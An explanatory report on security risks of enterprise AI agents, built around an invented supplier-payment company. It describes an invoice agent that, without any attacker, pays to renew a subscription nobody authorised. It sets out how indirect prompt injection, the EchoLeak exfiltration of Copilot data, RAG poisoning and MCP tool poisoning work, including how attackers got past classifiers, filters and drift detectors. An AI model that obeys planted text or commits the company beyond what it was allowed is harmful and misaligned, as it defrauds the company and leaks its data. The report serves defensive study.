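# AI agents as a security risk in enterprises: poisoned memory, messages between agents and unpredictable decisions

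## What does an enterprise agent read, remember and control?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test software, keep records and pay bills. These agents read text from inside and outside the company, often keep notes between sessions, and hold credentials for business systems. Someone who can add to the text an agent reads may therefore be able to steer how it uses those credentials, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug. Security teams also cannot list an agent's behaviour in advance as they can for an ordinary program, because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs (non-determinism).

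Many large firms have moved past trials of agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on respondents' own descriptions of their employers. They also don't represent business at large, because the sample leans heavily towards AI users, with nearly nine in ten reporting regular use of AI in some function. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, reports that only 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

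### One turn of the loop

Suppose a clerk in the accounts department asks an agent to pay the invoices that arrived this morning.

1. The clerk's instruction goes to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context and executes its tool calls.
2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it decides its next step: the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, a description of each available tool, and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions.
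3. The model produces output. Part of it is a tool call in a fixed format, here a request to search the mailbox for unread invoices.
4. The harness picks the tool call out of the output and runs the search with the agent's credentials.
5. The harness adds the result, the text of three emails, to the context.
6. The model runs again on the longer context and chooses the next step, which might be to open the first attachment.

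*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the same cycle, in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state. The agent repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to go on.

The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the bank. It writes text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output another component must validate before it is executed. The harness is the obvious place for that check but may not include it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, notes that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. Isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it, which differ depending on whether the harness runs on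 an employee's laptop, a company server or a provider's platform.

Outsiders can influence the agent at step 5, because the three emails are now in the same context as the clerk's request and a sentence in one of them can read like an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing another person's task.

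Few agents run for long without a person stepping in, or few did until recently. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the production agents they studied ran at most ten steps before needing human intervention. A ten-step limit would still let the clerk's agent complete a payment, because it can search the mailbox, open an attachment, look up the supplier, check for a duplicate and pay in five steps.

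### What the agent looks up and what it keeps

A model's training data does not include last week's change in a supplier's terms, so the agent has to look it up. In retrieval, software converts the agent's query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the context. This ranking does not account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it unless the designers add a separate check. Dehghantanha also notes that if retrieval ignores access rights, the agent can receive documents that its user has no permission to see.

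An agent system with persistent memory can store information as well as read it. At the end of a session, the model may write a summary or record a single fact, such as a supplier's preferred payment day, which the harness stores. Weeks later, the harness adds that entry to the context of a new task, where it looks like something the company already knows. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the agent security work at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an industry push to adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model. This moves risks from a controlled training process into daily operation. Supplier emails can change how the agent behaves a month later without requiring an engineer's approval.

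### Several agents and two protocols

Some companies split larger jobs among several agents. An orchestrator divides the task and delegates the parts to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context. Whatever a sub-agent sends back is added as text to the orchestrator's context. In a Deloitte survey of 501 senior US business leaders, only 15% said their companies had orchestrated multi-agent deployments at scale, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

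Two protocols come up repeatedly in this setting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to find and use the tools and data a server offers. Agent2Agent (A2A) gives agents a standard way to describe themselves to one another and exchange tasks and messages.

Both make it easy to plug in components from other companies over the internet, which is much of their appeal but also a source of risk. Sotiropoulos considers the identity and trust arrangements for agents emerging but immature. Approvals can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to change it after an update.

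### A company that pays its suppliers

The examples from here on use an invented company that uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The mail agent reads the supplier mailbox, including attachments, and can send replies. The records agent searches and edits a wiki of suppliers' contacts, payment terms and bank details, and can open suppliers' websites to check these details. The payment agent makes payments through the bank's payment interface. All three agents can read the wiki, and they share a memory store that each can write to. Payments of up to $5,000 need no approval, but a finance employee must approve larger ones.

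The mail agent acts as orchestrator. When an invoice arrives, the mail agent requests the supplier's details from the records agent and then sends the payment agent a request to pay. Each agent reaches its tools through MCP, and the three exchange messages through A2A. One of the tools, a tax number lookup service, belongs to an outside vendor.

A system's attack surface is the sum of the places where an attacker can try to influence it or get something out of it. For this company it includes every place where an outsider's text can enter:

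| Where the text sits | How an outsider's words get there | Which agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and quoted threads | Anyone with the address can write | Mail agent |
| Attachments | The sender composes the invoice, including any text too small or pale for a person to notice | Mail agent |
| Supplier websites | The site's owner writes the pages | Records agent |
| Tax-number service | The vendor writes the tool's description and its answers | Any agent that uses it |
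| The clerk's request | The clerk pastes in a passage from a supplier | Mail agent |
| Supplier wiki | Staff and the records agent copy details from emails and websites | All three |
| Memory store | Agents save summaries of what they have read | All three |
| Messages between agents | The mail agent repeats a supplier's wording, or an impostor poses as one of the agents | All three |

An attacker can use most of these without breaking into anything. Dehghantanha calls such an attacker a malicious content provider, someone who controls material that the agent may consume and who need not be a user of the system. In Dehghantanha's classification, an instruction in a prompt or a piece of content lasts for the session, whereas one in a document index or a memory store remains available to later sessions.

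A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha puts one where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches the software that executes it. The company has both, at the mailbox and at the bank interface. It also has less obvious ones, such as its internal wiki. The wiki fills up with details that suppliers sent in, although it looks like the vetted, access-controlled document collections that Dehghantanha contrasts with hostile web pages and emails. When the payment agent reads a bank account number there, the text may not show whether it came from an email or from a colleague who had telephoned the supplier. The number then lacks provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it.

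### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI uses three measures to assess how much damage text can do once it reaches an agent. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, what its tools let it do there, and where it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* ("blast radius" from here on) is the harm it could still do after every enforced control has acted. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

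For the payment agent, the reachable surface includes every account the bank interface can pay. The 5,000-dollar approval rule reduces the blast radius, but it limits only individual payments, not their total. The agent could make twenty payments of 4,900 dollars, or 98,000 dollars in all, without human approval. Unless the company also caps the daily total or the number of payments to a new account, the most the agent can pay out depends on how soon somebody checks the bank statement.

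An agent can also cause harm without moving money. The mail agent can read the whole supplier mailbox and write to anyone outside the company, so it can disclose contracts and prices. OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits that one action, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and they could leave by other routes. The records agent makes no payments, but if it writes a false bank account into the wiki, a finance employee could later approve a payment of 40,000 dollars to a thief.

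The approval step is also vulnerable, because the employee may be relying on what an agent has told her. Sotiropoulos describes a very similar case in which a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of policy requirements. The assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the finance operator approves the fraudulent payment.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may infer that renewing it would keep invoices flowing, and attempt the payment. An employee would recognise a new contract and refer the decision to a manager, and conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit,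 every component permits the agent's transaction, even though nobody at the company authorised the commitment. A spending limit alone cannot catch this because it checks only the size of the payment, and the problem is its purpose.

### The names OWASP gives these risks

Much of the security industry learned its vocabulary for web applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common weaknesses. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

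Several of the OWASP risks describe stages that a single bad invoice could pass through at the company above. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) occurs if instructions in the invoice make the mail agent serve the sender's purposes. Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers false content in the wiki or the memory store. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers forged or altered messages to the payment agent, and Tool Misuse (ASI02) covers harmful use of a payment interface that the agent is allowed to call. Cascading Failures (ASI08) occur when one agent's error spreads to the others, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) occurs when a persuasive summary convinces the finance employee. The other four risks are Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03), where an agent acts with more authority than it should have; Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), which would include a tampered tax-number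 service; Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05); and Rogue Agents (ASI10), which depart from their purpose and act on their own.

The entries overlap, so counting incidents by code would count some of them several times. The amount of evidence also varies across the ten entries. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks are not theoretical, and their announcement includes a named case for six of them, such as a memory attack on Google's Gemini assistant for ASI06. It includes none for insecure communication between agents or for cascading failures, the two entries that most depend on a company running several agents together.

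## How can text that an agent reads make it act?

An invoice can redirect the mail agent because the model receives the invoice's text in the same form as the clerk's request. Suppose an attacker poses as a supplier and emails an invoice whose footer contains an instruction, in pale grey type, to add new bank details to the company's wiki. The indirect prompt injection then works as follows.

1. The clerk asks the mail agent to process the morning's invoices.
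2. The mail agent opens the attachment and the harness extracts its text. Extraction drops the colour, so the footer is as legible to the model as the invoice total.
3. The harness adds the text to the context, after the company's standing instructions and the clerk's request.
4. The model computes its next output from the whole context. If it takes the footer as part of the job, it writes a message asking the records agent to change the bank details.
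5. The harness sends the message, because the format is valid and the mail agent has permission to contact the records agent.

Dehghantanha gives a similar example, in which a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains an attacker's instruction for any AI to download and run a program. The assistant can follow this instruction because it has a tool for running commands.

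### Instructions and data in one stream

Harnesses insert markers into the context to show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the first two priority. But the markers are also text. A model learns to follow them in training, and no mechanism prevents words in a tool result from affecting the next tool call. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, has warned that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

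Database programmers faced a similar problem and found a reliable fix. A search page may build its database command by pasting whatever a visitor types into a line of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, which can end the search term early and add a command, perhaps one that lists every customer. A parameterised query prevents this. The program first gives the database a command with a blank where the search term belongs, and the database works out the command's structure. The search term arrives separately, and the database treats it only as a value, so it can't change the command.

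A language model has no equivalent step. It must interpret the invoice to find the amount and due date, and the same computation chooses the next tool call. Some instructions in an invoice are legitimate. A supplier who asks the company to quote a reference number with its payment expects the agent to comply, so even if outside text were labelled perfectly, the agent would still have to decide which sentences to act on. According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions.

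Careful wording of an agent's standing instructions can help it resist hidden commands, but some wordings work much better than others. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, hid an instruction in a web page and had a simple agent summarise the page, with 50 runs for each variant. Without protective wording, the agent followed the hidden instruction to change its behaviour in 90% of runs and adopted a false role in 98%. A list of things not to do made little difference (100% and 94%). A general warning to expect attacks lowered both rates to 64%, while combining the list with a specific action to take in response lowered them to 4% and 0%. The experiments used small or older models, so these rates don't carry over to current ones, but they show that an agent's resistance can depend heavily on phrasing that a developer might regard as a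 matter of style.

### The confused deputy

The attacker in the invoice example cannot log in to the wiki, but the records agent makes the change with its own credentials. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses authority given by one party to do what another party wants.

Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. When a user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination, the compiler overwrote it, because the system checked the compiler's permissions rather than the user's.

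Engineers could repair such a compiler by making it use the user's own permissions for any file the user names, but an agent is harder to repair this way. By the time the mail agent requests new bank details, the clerk's request and the supplier's footer have both shaped the output, and the harness can't determine from the tool call whose instructions led to it. Restricting the agent to the clerk's permissions would not solve this, since the clerk may well be allowed to edit the wiki.

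Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and attributes every tool-layer attack in them to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the party an agent acts for. Chu classified the papers without a second reader to check the coding, so the uniform result partly reflects one researcher's judgment. The explanation does fit the invoice case, in which the agent treats a stranger's sentence as if it came from its employer.

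### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal information when an agent can access private data, read content from outsiders and send information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The mail agent can do all three, so a supplier could email it an instruction to attach a competitor's price list to a reply. Chu calls this type of harm emergent, meaning that it comes from a combination of authorised actions.

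The records agent sends no email, but it can still leak data in ways that are easy to overlook. It can open suppliers' websites, and each page address it requests goes to the site's owner. An attacker can make the agent put a contract price into that address. A query to the outside tax-number service could carry information out in the same way. Text shown to an employee can also leak data if it contains an image that the employee's device loads from an outside server.

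Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but makes the agent less useful. If a mail agent cannot send replies, a clerk has to answer the mail. If it cannot read old contracts, it will not notice when a supplier charges the wrong price. The company could have one agent read outside mail and another work with the contracts, but this only helps if the first cannot pass instructions to the second.

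The combination is a test for data theft, but other attacks don't require all of it. If the payment agent pays a false invoice, the attacker gets the money without seeing any private data.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product, combined all three. It answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from their mail, files and chats. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw that could make it leak that material, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

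The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, retrieval placed the email in the context next to internal documents. The email's text directed the model to pick out sensitive information from that context and write it into the address of an image. Copilot included the image in its answer, and when the employee's browser tried to load it, the request carried the information to a server the attacker controlled. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes the attack as needing no user interaction. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, but never had to open the email or click on a link.

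Microsoft already had defences along this path, and the researchers found a way around each one. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, so they worded the email as if for a human reader and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside server.

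Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. The fix closed this route, but the product still combines outside email with internal documents in one context because it depends on doing so.

### Filters and trained resistance

Developers still rely on filters. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened standing instructions, a detection service called Prompt Shields, and "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it. Other designs, such as Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, use controls outside the model to limit what untrusted text can influence.

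A filter that looks for suspicious wording can miss the same request in different words. Qiao and colleagues tested a publicly available injection classifier that screened requests to an agent. The agent could open a file it was not supposed to read. The classifier flagged a request to send the file to an outside address, but it passed a request that described the file as harmless, and the agent then read the file in four of five runs. In another test, a filter on the agent's output blocked any answer containing a secret code. Asking for the code in a different format got past the filter every time. In both tests the attacker typed the request directly, but someone who plants text in a document can reword it just as freely.

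Developers try to train the model itself to be less likely to follow planted instructions. OpenAI argues in *GPT-Red* (2026) that existing methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, don't scale with the models. It therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing against one another. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its products to resist malicious instructions while still completing the user's task. Resistance alone isn't enough, because a model that ignored everything in an invoice would be safe from instructions planted there but couldn't pay it.

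The method works well on OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that the share of indirect injections the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The attacks in the newer test come from the GPT-Red programme, which also supplied the training, and this is a reason to look for outside evidence. Astra's score also does not apply to every GPT-6 model. Cross reports 97.13% on indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol.

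### How often attacks succeed against the newest models

Gray Swan provides most of that outside evidence. It runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money, then turns successful attacks into test sets. Developers quote the results in their system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the size of the test set and a separate browser test by Anthropic. Gray Swan has since begun publishing results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and iAfrica reports the injection figures.

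| Model and conditions | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks in 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, safeguards off | Anthropic's browser test | Not given | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, safeguards on | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
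| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Where an attacker gets 15 attempts, the figure in the table is the chance that at least one succeeds. The browser safeguards are probes that check for injections in what the model reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before the harness executes them.

These rates are far lower than those of earlier models. In a previous Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Other developers' models have improved too. In July the best model from any other company in Anthropic's comparison, Meta's Muse Spark, still failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. By December two of Google's Gemini 4 models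 had the lowest rates on the tracker, with Anthropic's close behind. A company that chooses a model on grounds other than resistance to these attacks could end up with one as vulnerable as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download and run.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the test sets differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore reflects differences between the tests as well as the models. OpenAI has also replaced Astra with a newer version, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

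The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but if these were independent trials, a true success rate of about 2.3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. At a 2.3% success rate, an agent that opens thousands of pages a week could meet many successful attacks if enough of the pages were hostile. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the test result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that injection may never be fully solved.

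### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures how a model handles existing attacks, often written against another model. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's set come from contests held up to April 2026, five months before Astra's release. An attacker targeting a company's agent, however, can try new attacks on the current model and keep the ones that work.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). The defences included filters and trained models, and attackers' reported success rates against most of them had been near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This shows that a near-zero rate on a fixed set of attacks had been poor evidence of security. The study predates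 the models in the table, so it doesn't show that Astra or Opus 5 would fail as badly.

A Cisco study of 15 commercial models found a similar gap between attacks that used a single prompt and those that used a series of prompts adjusted to the model's replies. Using a series raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. With Amazon's Nova Micro, however, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The attackers typically rephrased a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts or escalated gradually, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

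This result applies only partly to indirect injection, because Cisco's attackers talked to the model directly, whereas someone who hides text in an invoice may never learn how the agent responded. But the mail agent replies to email, so a supplier who receives a reply to each doctored invoice gets some of the same feedback.

The developers also test against attacks outside fixed sets. GPT-Red generates new attacks, and Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques, which PYMNTS describes as still a meaningful risk. The disagreement is over how well models that resist these automated attackers will resist people who look for techniques nobody has trained against. Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 offers a partial answer. Some 4,500 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of their attempts succeeded. Even the hardest model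 to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. Gray Swan's contests cover jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates are not for injections alone, but they do come from people attacking current models.

The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its simulated office tasks produce the highest attack success rates against every developer's frontier models. It also claims that no other benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model within 15 attempts, so at least the second claim is wrong or out of date.

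The same model can also be far more vulnerable to attack in one job than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company can therefore learn little from a model's score in coding about how it will behave when it browses a supplier's website.

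Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is reasonable even for a model that resists 998 in 1,000 attacks, because an attacker can send another invoice tomorrow with almost no effort.

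## How can attackers poison the data that agents share?

Shared-data poisoning means planting false or hostile content in a store that agents retrieve information from. The content can affect every agent that looks something up there until somebody removes it, whereas a hidden instruction in an invoice affects the agent that opens the invoice. Companies' shared stores include wikis, support tickets, customer records, code repositories and vector databases, which hold passages of text together with their embeddings. Outsiders write to some of these directly. Anyone who opens a support ticket, for example, adds text that an agent may later read, and researchers have used a ticket to redirect ServiceNow's agents.

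The attacker needs little more than a way to write to the store. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties among the private stores at risk, and notes that the attacker doesn't need access to the model, its standing instructions or the search software. Dehghantanha distinguishes open wikis, which outsiders can poison, from closed collections, where poisoning may require an insider. The supplier wiki falls between the two, because outsiders can't edit it but provide much of its text.

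### How the search ranks passages

Retrieval usually compares embeddings by the angle between them. For a query embedding q and a passage embedding d, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

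Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the payment agent looks up the bank account of a supplier called Harrow Paper, and the query's embedding is (3, 4, 0). The wiki page with Harrow's bank details has the embedding (2, 2, 1). The products of the matching numbers add up to 6 + 8 + 0 = 14 and the lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 14/15, or about 0.93. The search returns the three passages with the highest scores.

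| Passage | Embedding | Similarity | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note about Harrow's account | (6, 9, 2) | 0.98 | – | 1 |
| Harrow's bank details | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 1 | 2 |
| Harrow's payment terms | (8, 4, 1) | 0.89 | 2 | 3 |
| Record of a phone call confirming the account | (6, 7, 6) | 0.84 | 3 | 4 (not returned) |
| Harrow's holiday opening hours | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 4 | 5 (not returned) |

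The planted note puts a false account number in the agent's context. It also pushes out the record of the phone call, which would have supported the real number. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this second effect separately, because it does harm before the model has read a word of the planted text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for having a model answer from retrieved passages.)

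### The two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions a planted text must meet to make a model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a target question. The text must rank among the top results for that question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the wrong answer after reading it (the generation condition).

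The researchers met the two conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first was a copy of the target question, because an exact copy is the closest possible match. The second was a short passage in which GPT-4 presented the wrong answer as fact. In one example, it wrote that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. If a passage failed to mislead a model in a trial, GPT-4 wrote another, and it needed about two tries on average.

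Researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. In a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the rate with PaLM 2 was 91%. A large store offers little protection because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. Each planted text combined a copy of the question with a false passage, and the study also tested these two parts separately on the Wikipedia collection. The search reliably found the copy of the question, but planting it alone changed the answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time.

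The 97% figure comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The search returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read only planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the search results. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, adds that such a test can't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence.

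### One planted document and newer systems

Korn allowed the attacker one document per question and had each search return ten passages. The document presented the false answer as the latest information and the correct one as a common error from outdated sources. Korn used GPT-5-mini, the same large Wikipedia collection and 921 questions for which the search normally found the right evidence.

A basic system that searched once and then answered gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The rate was 24.4% for a second design, which let the same model use code to work through all the material on a topic and compare its parts. The two designs were about equally accurate on clean data. The attacker had not tailored the poisoned documents to either design, so a determined attacker might do better than 24.4%.

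For three of the four designs Korn tested, the document's advantage over a plainly written falsehood came mostly from its wording, not from a better search ranking. This matters for payments because a company can get the same message, that a supplier's old bank details are out of date, from a fraudster or from a supplier that has really changed banks.

The choice of model also matters. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents containing harmful technical advice and counted how often each model passed it on. Both models did poorly in this small test. GPT-5.3 passed on the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14 of 15.

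Thornton mainly proposes combining embedding search with keyword search, which ranks passages higher when they share words with the query. In a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, embedding search alone returned both planted documents in 38% of 50 attacks, while the combined search returned both in none. When the attacker optimised the documents for both kinds of search, the rate rose to between 20% and 44%. The defence requires few resources and is worth having, but it works best against text that a program has tuned to resemble the query mathematically. It helps less against a false note headed "Harrow Paper bank account", because the note already contains the words that a relevant query would use.

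The same study includes a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents written for other collections were never retrieved, but those written with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second every time, though in only three scenarios. Keeping the choice of embedding model private therefore makes this kind of attack harder, but many companies use a public one.

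*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined three defences. A screen checked each document as it entered the store, a scorer moved passages from trusted sources up the ranking, and three models from different vendors voted on the answer. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, the full system reduced attack success from 79% to 1%. The researchers then left the copied question out of the planted documents and gave each one a plausible title. All 500 documents got past the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with all three defences running, compared with 56% with none.

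The vote failed because all three models read the same poisoned passages. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a detector that looks for odd patterns in search scores. The detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one retrieved passage was poisoned, but none when five were, because no honest passages remained for comparison.

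All of these experiments assume that the attacker can add documents, so their success rates apply only once the false text is in the collection. They used public collections or a vendor's documentation, so they don't measure how hard it is to get a page into a wiki with restricted editing.

### A false fact contains no command

An attacker can plant an instruction ("when asked about X, answer Y") or a false fact. When Zou and colleagues tried both on the Wikipedia collection, the instruction succeeded 62% of the time and the false fact 97%. On another set of questions, the rates were 93% and 99%. The researchers also note that existing detectors are good at finding planted instructions.

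Those detectors look for instructions aimed at the model. A wiki page with the wrong account number for Harrow Paper reads like any other supplier page. Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't help either, because the page contains none. The model looks up the account number and uses it, as it is supposed to.

At the example company, the fraud could go like this:

1. The attacker, posing as Harrow Paper, emails a notice of new bank details.
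2. The mail agent passes the notice on, and the records agent updates the wiki as it does for real suppliers.
3. Three weeks later, Harrow sends a genuine invoice for $4,800.
4. The payment agent finds the account in the wiki and pays the thief. The amount is below the $5,000 limit, so nobody has to approve it.

The invoice is real, the supplier is on file and the amount is right, so checking the day's incoming mail would reveal nothing wrong.

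Changing an existing page is also easier than getting a new one to the top of the results. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) altered figures in passages about US tax and benefits and measured how far the embeddings moved. When a tax deduction was raised from $15,000 to $65,000, the old and new versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Patil tried 174 such changes with two embedding models, and detectors set to common thresholds (a shift of 0.05 or 0.08) flagged none.

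This is because many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens, or word pieces, in a passage. If t of n tokens change and each of their vectors moves by at most B, the average moves by at most (t/n) × B, however large the change in the amount. Patil presents this as a proof, but it has a gap because changing one token also alters its neighbours' vectors in these models, so the measurements are better evidence. An account number has more digits than a tax deduction and might move the embedding further, but it is still a small part of a page.

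An altered page therefore keeps its place in the ranking, so the attacker meets the retrieval condition without extra work. The generation condition is also easier to meet, because the edit has removed the correct number and the agent may find nothing that contradicts the false one.

### Tool descriptions

Agents that connect to the same MCP server also share its tool descriptions, which the harness adds to each agent's context. A hostile description therefore reaches these agents without having to rank high in a search. *MCPTox* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming this attack tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the description enters the context at registration, so it can influence an agent's decisions before the agent has called any tool.

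The vendor of the tax-number service could, for example, write in its description that every query must include the supplier's bank details. All the agents that use the service would read this, and it would look like an ordinary usage rule. Attackers do have to write the injection specifically for a description. Both *MCPTox* and *MCP-ITP* report that injections written for other places work much less well there.

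A tool's description can also change after the company has approved the tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) calls this a "rug pull" and notes that MCP servers don't monitor descriptions in real time. It also describes an attacker registering a tool under the same name as a legitimate one and claiming that the original is obsolete.

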